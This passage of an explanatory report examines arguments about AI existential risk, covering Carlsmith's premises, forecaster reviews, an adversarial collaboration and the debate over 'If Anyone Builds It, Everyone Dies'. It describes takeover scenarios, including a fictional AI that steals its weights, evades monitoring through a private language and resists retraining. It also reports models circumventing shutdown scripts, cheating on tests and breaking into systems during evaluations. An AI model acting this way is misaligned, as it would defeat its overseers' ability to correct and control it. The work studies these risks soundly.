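The survey can't show this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment, and some of them make it their career. The safety researchers were presumably in the group that knew the terms, and nearly all of them strongly disagreed that an AI can always be turned off. The groups are also small. If all 111 people answered, only about 26 knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of 26 is four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the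 risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

In the one experiment that could have shown a causal effect, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one about alignment by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. One short passage is a weak test of what thorough study would do, but this result and Gates's finding that many people accepted the argument on first hearing give little support to the idea that skeptics would be persuaded if they knew the literature.

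### Six premises with probabilities attached

Carlsmith made disagreements easier to locate by asking people to put a probability on each step of the argument. The wording in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is more exact than the plain version at the start of this report. It sets a deadline of 2070 and defines the systems by three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The fourth premise requires them to seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.

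Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so anyone who accepts this structure can multiply the six probabilities to get the chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers and alignment researchers, gave their own numbers. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table uses the median of their final answers. The reviewers' columns leave out one answer to the last premise, from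 a reviewer who seems to have misread the question, and some reviewers didn't give a number for every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Median reviewer | Range of reviewers | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
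| 4. Some will seek power and do great damage | 65% | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. This will permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 50% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | about 3% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Their figure for the difficulty of alignment matched the median reviewer's. For the last three premises, Carlsmith's combined probability was 25% and theirs was 0.5%. The fifth premise accounts for the largest part of this fiftyfold difference. The superforecasters thought that people might well build misaligned AI, but did not think it would end with humanity losing control for good.

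Carlsmith's numbers date from April 2021, and the superforecasters gave their final answers in the first months after GPT-4. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, although they gave 80% to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify the gap. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because the third property could mean two things.

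### What the reviewers found missing

Several reviewers disagreed about correction, the idea that serious damage from a misaligned system also alerts people to the problem, which they may then fix. Carlsmith discusses correction at length, but a list of six premises can easily hide it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the fifth premise a 20% probability, thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. He expected competing AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power to help.

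Daniel Kokotajlo, who put it at 95%, saw many ways people could fail to get a suitable warning. Nate Soares thought only a narrow range of abilities would let a system do great damage and still leave people able to correct it. A discontinuity, meaning a jump in AI ability so sharp that lessons from earlier systems may not carry over, would make that range easy to miss. Carlsmith says his argument doesn't require a discontinuity. But if AI improves gradually, defenders of the argument have to explain why people won't learn from a series of smaller failures.

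The philosopher David Wallace questioned a different assumption, that developers can make a system very capable without knowing how to set its goals. The third premise is plausible only if they can. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's motivations to build such a system at all, and one of the anonymous reviewers raised a similar possibility. The agents of 2026 count against the strong form of this view, since developers have made them highly capable but still find it hard to predict how alignment training will generalize. Longer and more ambitious tasks may still require better control.

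The sixth premise, that losing power to AI permanently would be a catastrophe, contains a value judgment. Carlsmith considered it close to certain, while the superforecasters gave it a 40% probability. Aschenbrenner thought the values of uncorrected systems might be only slightly wrong and could even be better than ours. Christian Tarsney suggested that people might have been wrong to keep power from the systems that took it. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to forecasters on this premise because it is largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting events is little help in answering it.

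Some reviewers objected to the list of premises itself, because multiplying many probabilities can make a conclusion look unlikely when each one is only slightly too low. If someone gives 80% to each of six premises that deserve 90%, the result is 26% instead of 53%. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their median was 1% when they were asked directly. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic, because multiplying the medians for separate questions doesn't give the median of everyone's products.

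The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could happen, so everything that might stop it counts against the risk. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which might also take several steps. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that when an argument isn't split into separate steps, it can be hard to see how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises and also in terms of what would have to go right.

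Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly toward the superforecasters' estimates. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, and the superforecasters' written reasons hadn't persuaded him. He suspected that forecasters and worried researchers often agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Such a disagreement can persist even when every premise is stated.

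### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments left both sides' views largely unchanged. One participant later commented that their group had hardly argued at all. After the tournament, the institute tried to find out whether longer discussion would help.

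In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. They read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, gives the following medians:

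| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

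The concerned group lowered its forecast by five percentage points, but many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their forecasts. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would follow and when. The institute traces the gap to four questions: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

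The last two belong to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which the other superforecasters had also doubted most. Newcomers who hear a short version of the argument rarely hear either one defended. The stories about genies and paperclips go quickly from a machine with the wrong goal to the end of humanity.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an evaluation group, or a similar organization would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. But the answer should close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The models that got around a shutdown script in 2025 did so while working on math problems, which is only a small part of what the question covers.

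Part of the disagreement was about arguments in general. The skeptics doubted that multi-step theoretical arguments are much use for predicting the future, and said they would pay more attention to real demonstrations. Supplying a missing premise may not persuade such skeptics, because it makes the argument longer. The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

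The institute says that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Soares and Lifland had complained about the same omission in Carlsmith's list. One side assumes humanity will survive unless there is an argument that it won't, while the other thinks survival needs an argument too. The assumption that survival is the default is easy to miss because it determines which premises people think of listing.

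The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. The concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics. The two groups found it very hard to persuade each other, but this is weak evidence about what would happen in a more typical group.

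Forecasting records don't yet show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Since 2025 the institute has also put questions to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which will make it easier to see how views change as the technology does.

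### Which premises people leave unstated

These studies recorded which premises people rejected, and none of them counted how many premises were missing. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to count them in conversation. They used language models to extract arguments about the effects of AI from a popular interview podcast, and later extended the analysis to episodes up to March 2026. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Some kinds of premise went unstated much more often than others:

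| Kind of premise | Example | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Human extinction would be terrible | 42.5% |
| Definition | Controlling a superintelligence means controlling it forever | 39.7% |
| Cause | A system that can rewrite itself can escape its safeguards | 32.3% |
| Fact | No complex program has ever stayed free of bugs | 9.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving | 4.9% |

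Like the surgeons' lessons, these figures suggest that readers should look for missing conditions before missing facts. Speakers usually state their facts and forecasts but often leave out what connects them to the conclusion.

The 76% is less precise than it looks. The models assumed that each speaker was making a coherent argument and added the premises it needed, so they would give a muddled argument a sensible premise that the speaker may never have held. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but a premise can fill a gap without being the one the speaker had in mind, as with the museum's opening hours. People also leave more out in conversation than in a careful paper.

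Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments conflicted. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, and only 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they did when they built filters to block spam, whereas Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

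Speakers may leave their values unstated because they expect nearly everyone to share them. That assumption is probably safe for the view that extinction would be bad, but less safe in arguments about losing power, since the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

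## Readers' questions about If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A book has more room than a podcast to state its premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 for readers new to the subject, and their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added a long online supplement of questions and answers. MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* says they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument, and asks readers to submit a question if something important is missing. By that standard, the book has a gap if a premise appears only in the supplement, and the argument itself may have one if a necessary premise appears in neither.

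*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the book's argument. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in new conditions. Training a system to succeed also gives it something like wants, which only roughly match what its developers intended. A superintelligence would pursue these strange wants with enormous skill. People would be in its way, or would die because it used up what they need to live, and they would lose any fight with it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they call for a worldwide halt.

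Three chapters tell a story about how this might happen. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, working overnight on difficult mathematics problems. Sable forms plans of its own, steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the planet.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* appeared on LessWrong soon afterwards. The reviewer had a background in academic social science and national security, and read a blog popular with people who worry about AI, but had not thought much about the risk. They had considered extinction far-fetched and suspected AI executives of promoting the idea because it made their products sound impressive. After reading the book, they were unsure. They said they would instantly press a button that paused AI without side effects, but they found three steps of the book's argument unsupported.

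### Why would it want to survive, and what would survive?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs will have desires nobody can predict, but Sable, the AI in its fictional scenario, has a very predictable desire to stay in existence. The reviewer asked how Yudkowsky and Soares could know this. An AI that doesn't care whether people survive might not care about its own survival either, and the reviewer found no argument about this in the book.

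The premise is instrumental convergence, and MIRI's *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the supplement, states it outright. At least one other reader found it in the book. Peter Wildeford, whose summary Max Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), lists self-preservation among the book's central points. So the reviewer had missed a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. But the reviewer had consulted both the book and the supplement, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made the premise easy to find.

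Commenters improved on the standard answer. One wrote that you can't enjoy a film if you are dead. The reviewer agreed, but pointed out that if your goal is only that somebody watches the film, your death may not matter. Another commenter then restated the premise to say that an AI with a goal wants the world to keep containing something powerful that shares the goal, which often means avoiding shutdown, but not always.

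This version also explains why an AI would resist changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which was another of the reviewer's questions. People rarely mind that their desires will change over time, but if developers retrain an AI to want something else, there may be nothing left that pursues the old goal.

It is harder to say what would survive. Sable seems to think it survives as long as copies with its weights are running somewhere. Its copies also work together. The reviewer compared weights to DNA. Few people would agree to be killed and replaced by a clone, and identical twins don't automatically cooperate. The same weights can also behave differently with different instructions.

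Whether copies cooperate depends on what they want. Two copies will compete if each wants the last ticket to a film, but they can work together if both want the film to have an audience. The story therefore needs the premise that the copies' goals concern the world and not themselves. No commenter offered much defense of this premise. One, who thought training would give AIs goals, admitted having no idea how AIs would think of their own continuity. This leaves a gap in the argument, though it matters only for takeovers that need many copies to act together.

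### Why would it never have enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise that an AI's drives will be boundless. They write that it will probably have at least one preference it can satisfy slightly better with "one more gram of matter or one more joule of energy". They add that a millionaire would still accept a billion dollars. The supplement makes the same point about an AI that could meet most of its goals with a single power plant.

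The reviewer answered that people usually stop because their desires conflict, not because they have had enough. The reviewer wanted the mosquitoes in their yard dead and knew of a pesticide that would kill them, but didn't spray because it would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

An open-ended preference leads an AI to take everything only if nothing else it values gives it a reason to stop. Suppose each extra unit of resources is worth half as much to the AI as the one before, so that the first five are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Another unit always adds something, so the AI is never fully satisfied. But if taking each unit also reduces the value it gets from something else by 0.1, it stops after the fourth, because the fifth would add only 0.0625.

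People are in danger, then, only if the AI has no preference strong enough to make it spare them. The passage about grams and joules doesn't establish this, but MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* says that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". The reviewer thought that a little alignment might help a lot if an AI's drives limited one another, whereas MIRI doubts that there will be even a little. This shows that they disagree about what training produces.

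One commenter argued that an AI could be dangerous without boundless drives. Mosquitoes are alive only because they aren't enough of a nuisance, which is a poor position to be in. People and AIs will probably compete for resources, so an AI with ordinary ambitions could still find people inconvenient and care too little to put up with them. This argument replaces the premise of boundless drives with two others, that people will get in the AI's way and that it won't care much about them, and the second is again the disputed one.

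The reviewer also asked why an AI's goals should be coherent when clever people agonize over theirs and change their minds. The passages on boundless preferences don't answer this, nor do the theorems that alignment writers used to cite as evidence of coherence settle it. A commenter replied that an AI undecided about its goals wouldn't necessarily serve people. That is true, but the reviewer had argued only that such an AI might do nothing drastic.

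Some safety researchers have begun to consider AIs whose drives are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety work because of its drive to score well. Satisfying that drive might let it concentrate on the work. The proposal is for systems that can't yet plausibly overpower their developers, so it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires only one open-ended preference in a far more powerful system.

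### Could it attack and lose?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. The reviewer said the argument depends on this division and asked why there would be nothing in between. Stronger armies sometimes lose through bad luck. Similarly, an AI with roughly human judgment and superhuman hacking skills might try to start a nuclear war by fooling radar systems into reporting a missile attack, and the attempt might succeed or fail.

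The reviewer could think of two reasons for leaving this period out. AI might improve itself so quickly that the period hardly matters, or it might wait until it was sure to win. The reviewer rejected the second reason because people often start wars too early and an AI that expects retraining might not have time to wait.

A commenter objected that people can rarely count on becoming relatively stronger by waiting, whereas an AI might be able to. Another answered that an AI also faces a threat from stronger successors, since nobody will be trying to give them its goals and companies retire old models.

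The supplement agrees with the reviewer more than the book's distinction between before and after would suggest. MIRI's page on instrumental convergence says that possible rivals might force a young AI to act prematurely. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* begins its answer with "Maybe". It says that a superintelligence wouldn't give a warning, so any warning would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson. NASA could trace the Apollo 1 fire to likely causes and fix them, while AI companies retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong inside it. The page also notes that COVID did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. The reviewer was more hopeful that a failed attack would create the political will to stop. Kraus says that assessing MIRI's sweeping claim about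 how badly humanity responds to shocks would take a separate book.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a period in which an AI might attack and lose, but a reader of the book alone could easily miss this. In the comments, one person complained that Yudkowsky had repeated the division into before and after more than he had explained it. A defender of the book agreed that the picture glosses over some things, and said it was legitimate to criticize Yudkowsky's approach for barely addressing the transition.

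The same defender argued that if warnings are likely, that is a reason to doubt that anyone will get to build a superintelligence, but not to doubt that everyone would die if someone did. Here "it" means an AI that could confidently outmaneuver all of humanity, so this defense of the title partly relies on including the AI's victory in the definition.

The reviewer's knowledge of international relations helped them assess the proposed treaty. They pointed out that the book keeps comparing AI to nuclear weapons without mentioning the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all nuclear projects under UN supervision and then destroy the American arsenal. The plan failed in circumstances the reviewer considered much more favorable than those an AI treaty would face. A commenter replied that countries have broken weapons treaties and still benefited from them.

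### Collier, Harms and the discontinuity

Clara Collier knows the field and worries about superintelligence herself. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, she argued that the book depends on a premise it barely defends. In the first version of the review, she identified this premise as an intelligence explosion, in which AIs that improve themselves become better at improving themselves. She called it "load-bearing for everything that follows" and noted that the book gives it two sentences in the introduction.

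Harms, who works at MIRI, answered that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. The book's story deliberately has Sable, its fictional AI, unable to improve itself much until it has taken control. Harms compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers' experience with spacecraft would still be relevant, but they would get only one shot at deflecting the asteroid because a miss would kill everyone. Present alignment research can likewise be useful and still fall short.

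In the comments, Collier agreed that her wording had been inaccurate. She stood by a narrower claim, that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Overnight, Sable acquires the ability and desire to escape, and its thoughts develop into something like a new language that Galvanic's monitoring tools can't follow. She asked why, if Sable were just a stronger version of models that already cheat on programming tests, the lessons from those models would not help contain it. Like the semi-outsider, she also asked why all copies of Sable would stay aligned with one another.

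One commenter accused Collier of misreading the story, since engineers had built the private language into Sable and earlier versions had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier accepted part of the correction. Another commenter thought her point about monitoring still held, but offered an example that involves no sudden jump. In it, a humorless overseer reads the thoughts of a model that gradually learns sarcasm, and fails to notice that the same words now mean something else. The example shows that oversight can fail gradually, but not that people would be unable to notice and fix the failure.

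Harms may be right about the argument, but other informed readers have taken self-improvement to be part of it. Another critique, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, includes self-improvement in its restatement of the book's case. The supplement also encourages this reading, since MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes an AI "crossing some intelligence thresholds and snowballing into superintelligence".

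Collier and Harms had started with a dispute about one premise, and the discussion separated it into several:

| Premise | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|
| An AI improves itself explosively | No, and Collier withdrew this claim |
| The first dangerous AI is radically unlike earlier ones | Collier says yes, Harms says no |
| At some point, misaligned AI could take control and nobody could stop it | Yes |
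| Safety methods that worked before that point will fail after it | Yes, if everyone is certain to die; for serious danger, it is enough that they may fail |

### One shot at what?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the third premise. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises clearly and give no reason for a sharp line between before and after. They compare AI to genetic engineering that makes each generation somewhat smarter. After many generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but people could have corrected problems along the way, so no single attempt would have had to succeed. They also point out that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet it still can't take over the world.

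A commenter on Harms's post had already answered an earlier version of this argument by defining the one shot more carefully, as the first time that AI has enough power to take control and people can't contain a failure. A critic can say that this will never happen, because other institutions and AIs will always be strong enough to contain a failure, or accept that it will happen and expect people to be much better at alignment by then. Barnett and colleagues mostly take the first position. The Microsoft example supports them only if the checks on powerful AIs grow as fast as the AIs do. Slow progress makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

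They also object that the misbehavior MIRI cites as evidence of alien drives, such as flattery and blackmail, is distinctly human. A commenter replied that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. If so, the argument requires only that AI's drives differ from ours in ways that matter, not that they are alien, and the book's stronger claim makes its case harder to defend.

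In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, alignment researcher Boaz Barak concentrates on the fourth premise. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each used in the real world. If the tendency to scheme grows from one model to the next, developers should see increasingly large failures well before one that could kill everyone. Barak doesn't believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a sixteen-hour run like Sable's.

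In the comments on Barak's post, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky says that even if progress is continuous, there is still a gap between failures people can learn from and cases where "failure kills the observer". MIRI's *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the full reason, which doesn't depend on speed. Its example is testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. He has never had the chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a different kind of opportunity. Similarly, an AI that can't take over hasn't faced the choice that matters, and an AI that researchers can fool into thinking it has that choice is less capable than the one they need to worry about.

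This is the clearest defense of the one-shot premise, and it belonged in the book. It shows that conditions will differ, but not that alignment will fail under them. Another commenter made this objection by pointing out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Defenders of the premise have to explain why taking an AI from before to after is more dangerous than taking a machine to Australia.

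One of Barak's commenters described a case in which the premise would be plausible. In it, all AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Even if progress were gradual, researchers could study only schemers too weak to hide their intentions, and these might differ in important ways from schemers that can hide them. The commenter still expected that researchers would probably find reasonably similar cases to study, but thought they could easily run out of time. The premise is plausible under conditions that people can describe and partly test, but neither the book nor the supplement shows that those conditions will hold.

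### Must everyone die, or might they?

Collier's most effective criticism was about the strength of the book's conclusion. She said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no current plan can work, which is much harder to show. Harms conceded that the book doesn't provide an argument that death is certain, and added that it is hard to know how good alignment research will be when someone first builds a superintelligence. Another defender replied that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome obvious unless people learn something surprising, and that they never claimed a conclusive proof.

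The supplement doesn't close the gap between "may fail" and "will fail" either, so the gap is in the argument itself. It affects how large the risk is, even if the case for caution still holds. A commenter on *The Problem*, a shorter statement of MIRI's case, estimated that three years of work with AIs of nearly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's guess, but it shows how a premise may considerably change the probability of a conclusion that doesn't depend on it.

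Kraus asked what the rest of the world would be doing in the meantime. At the start of the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics when Kraus wrote in 2025. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects a rogue AI of the cyberattacks and the plague that follow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026. By then, companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. People were therefore noticing failures far short of a takeover, as the semi-outsider and Barak had expected. MIRI had also expected such warnings, but predicted that people would make poor use of them.

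## How to organize an explanation so that its premises show

The semi-outsider who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* missed a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares had defended, so an argument's arrangement matters as well as its content. Alignment writers have tried at least four arrangements: prose with analogies, numbered premises, pages ordered by prerequisite, and collections of questions and answers.

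### Why readers get lost

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* offers a reason why specialists skip steps when they explain. An inferential distance is the number of steps between what a reader already accepts and what the writer wants to show. He argued that people evolved in small bands whose members knew much the same things, so they rarely had to explain anything more than one step away. Specialists still explain as if their listeners were one step away. When a listener is five steps away, the claim sounds absurd and the specialist sounds like a crank. He recommended starting from something the audience already accepts and supplying every step from there.

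The evolutionary explanation is speculative, though research on the curse of knowledge supports the claim that people misjudge the distance. The idea is also easy to abuse, because a writer can blame any doubt on the reader's distance from the subject, even when the step the reader doubts is wrong.

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google, described a related problem in *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the problems they leave to fix later when they write code in a hurry. Olah and Carter argued that researchers build up a similar debt when they publish new results without making older ones easy to understand, so every newcomer has to work through the same difficulties. One person's clear explanation could save thousands of readers time, but researchers get little credit for writing it. The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal devoted to clear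 explanations of machine learning. Its editors suspended it in 2021, partly because its volunteers were burned out.

### Prose with analogies

An analogy can let a reader skip several steps of an argument by borrowing a conclusion from something familiar. This makes the argument quick to grasp and easy to remember, but the reader may not notice which steps they skipped.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, has compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. When Koçak and colleagues analyzed his argument, they found that it relied partly on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. A record of past failures is weaker support for calling something impossible than the laws of physics, which rule out perpetual motion. Yampolskiy gave other reasons, such as that a program able to rewrite itself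 could store parts of its code elsewhere. But someone who remembers only the comparison will probably think the case against permanent control is as strong as the case against perpetual motion.

Even *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, best known for its numbered premises, uses an analogy to explain why people might release a dangerous system. Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees much smarter than people and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines or successful business strategies. In a pandemic, people would find it very hard to refuse the chimps' help. As more people relied on them, the chimps would get more chances to seize power.

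The story makes the temptation easy to understand. It also assumes that the chimps don't care about helping people for its own sake, which is close to the premise that critics of the argument dispute. Carlsmith states this assumption, but in parentheses, so anyone retelling the story could easily leave it out.

### Numbered premises

Numbering the premises lets readers say exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, let forecasters see that they disagreed with him most about whether misaligned AI would permanently disempower everyone.

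A list can also look more complete than it is. Readers tend to argue about the premises in front of them, and reviewers such as David Wallace had to point out an assumption underneath one of Carlsmith's premises. But the main objection to numbered premises concerns what happens when people assign probabilities to them.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and advised people never to use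 it.

Silver probably pictured the same weak candidate at every stage. Suppose instead that a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, the chance of passing any one stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably a strong one, so passing the later stages becomes much more likely.

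| Stage | Chance judged at the start | Chance after passing all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 1.6% | 27% |

The right answer is 27%. We can make the same mistake with AI risk. If alignment turned out to be hard and companies released power-seeking systems anyway, we would have learned that people handle this kind of problem badly, and we should be less confident that they would handle the next stage well. It is hard to fully account for such a discovery while only imagining it.

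Two other errors can make the result too low. A chain of premises describes only one route to the conclusion, and there may be others. People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a skeptic can lower the total by splitting steps. If a step deserves 70%, splitting it into three steps that people rate at 80% each lowers it to 51%.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he saw only one realistic route to success. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He also pointed out that people often multiply the rates for each step of a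 sale to estimate how many prospective customers will buy, which he said works much better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure those rates, but nobody has data on how often AI systems take over.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use the method and acknowledge the danger. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), they say that small probabilities are "nearly guaranteed" once somebody accepts a structure with many uncertain steps. They therefore ask whether their framework is a trick, and stress that each probability must be estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

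Carlsmith's shorter version of his argument has three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 5%, the same result as his original six premises gave. He admits that this match is only weakly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

People can make the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Suppose there are six independent routes to a disaster and the right probability for each is 3%. The chance of at least one is 17%. Someone who assigns each route 10%, which sounds just as modest, would get 47%.

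All these errors come from the probabilities, not from the list of premises. A writer who only wants to show what an argument depends on can number the premises and leave the probabilities out. Readers who assign their own probabilities can compare them for each premise without multiplying them together.

### Pages ordered by prerequisite

Arbital, a website that grew out of an idea of Yudkowsky's, was an ambitious attempt to deal with inferential distance. Writers could list the subjects a reader needed to know before starting a page, offer alternative versions of the page, called lenses, and insert red links to pages that didn't exist yet. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, red links showed readers that an idea still needed an explanation. Few formats show readers such gaps, and red links could mark only the ones the writer already knew about.

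Arbital, which had a plan for reducing research debt, ended in 2017. The developer who ran it wrote in *What's up with Arbital?* that the team hadn't found enough people willing to spend the time to write good explanations of mathematics. The team then tried to build a debate site, but its members disagreed about how to do it and moved too slowly. People loved the idea, he found, but imagined somebody else writing the content.

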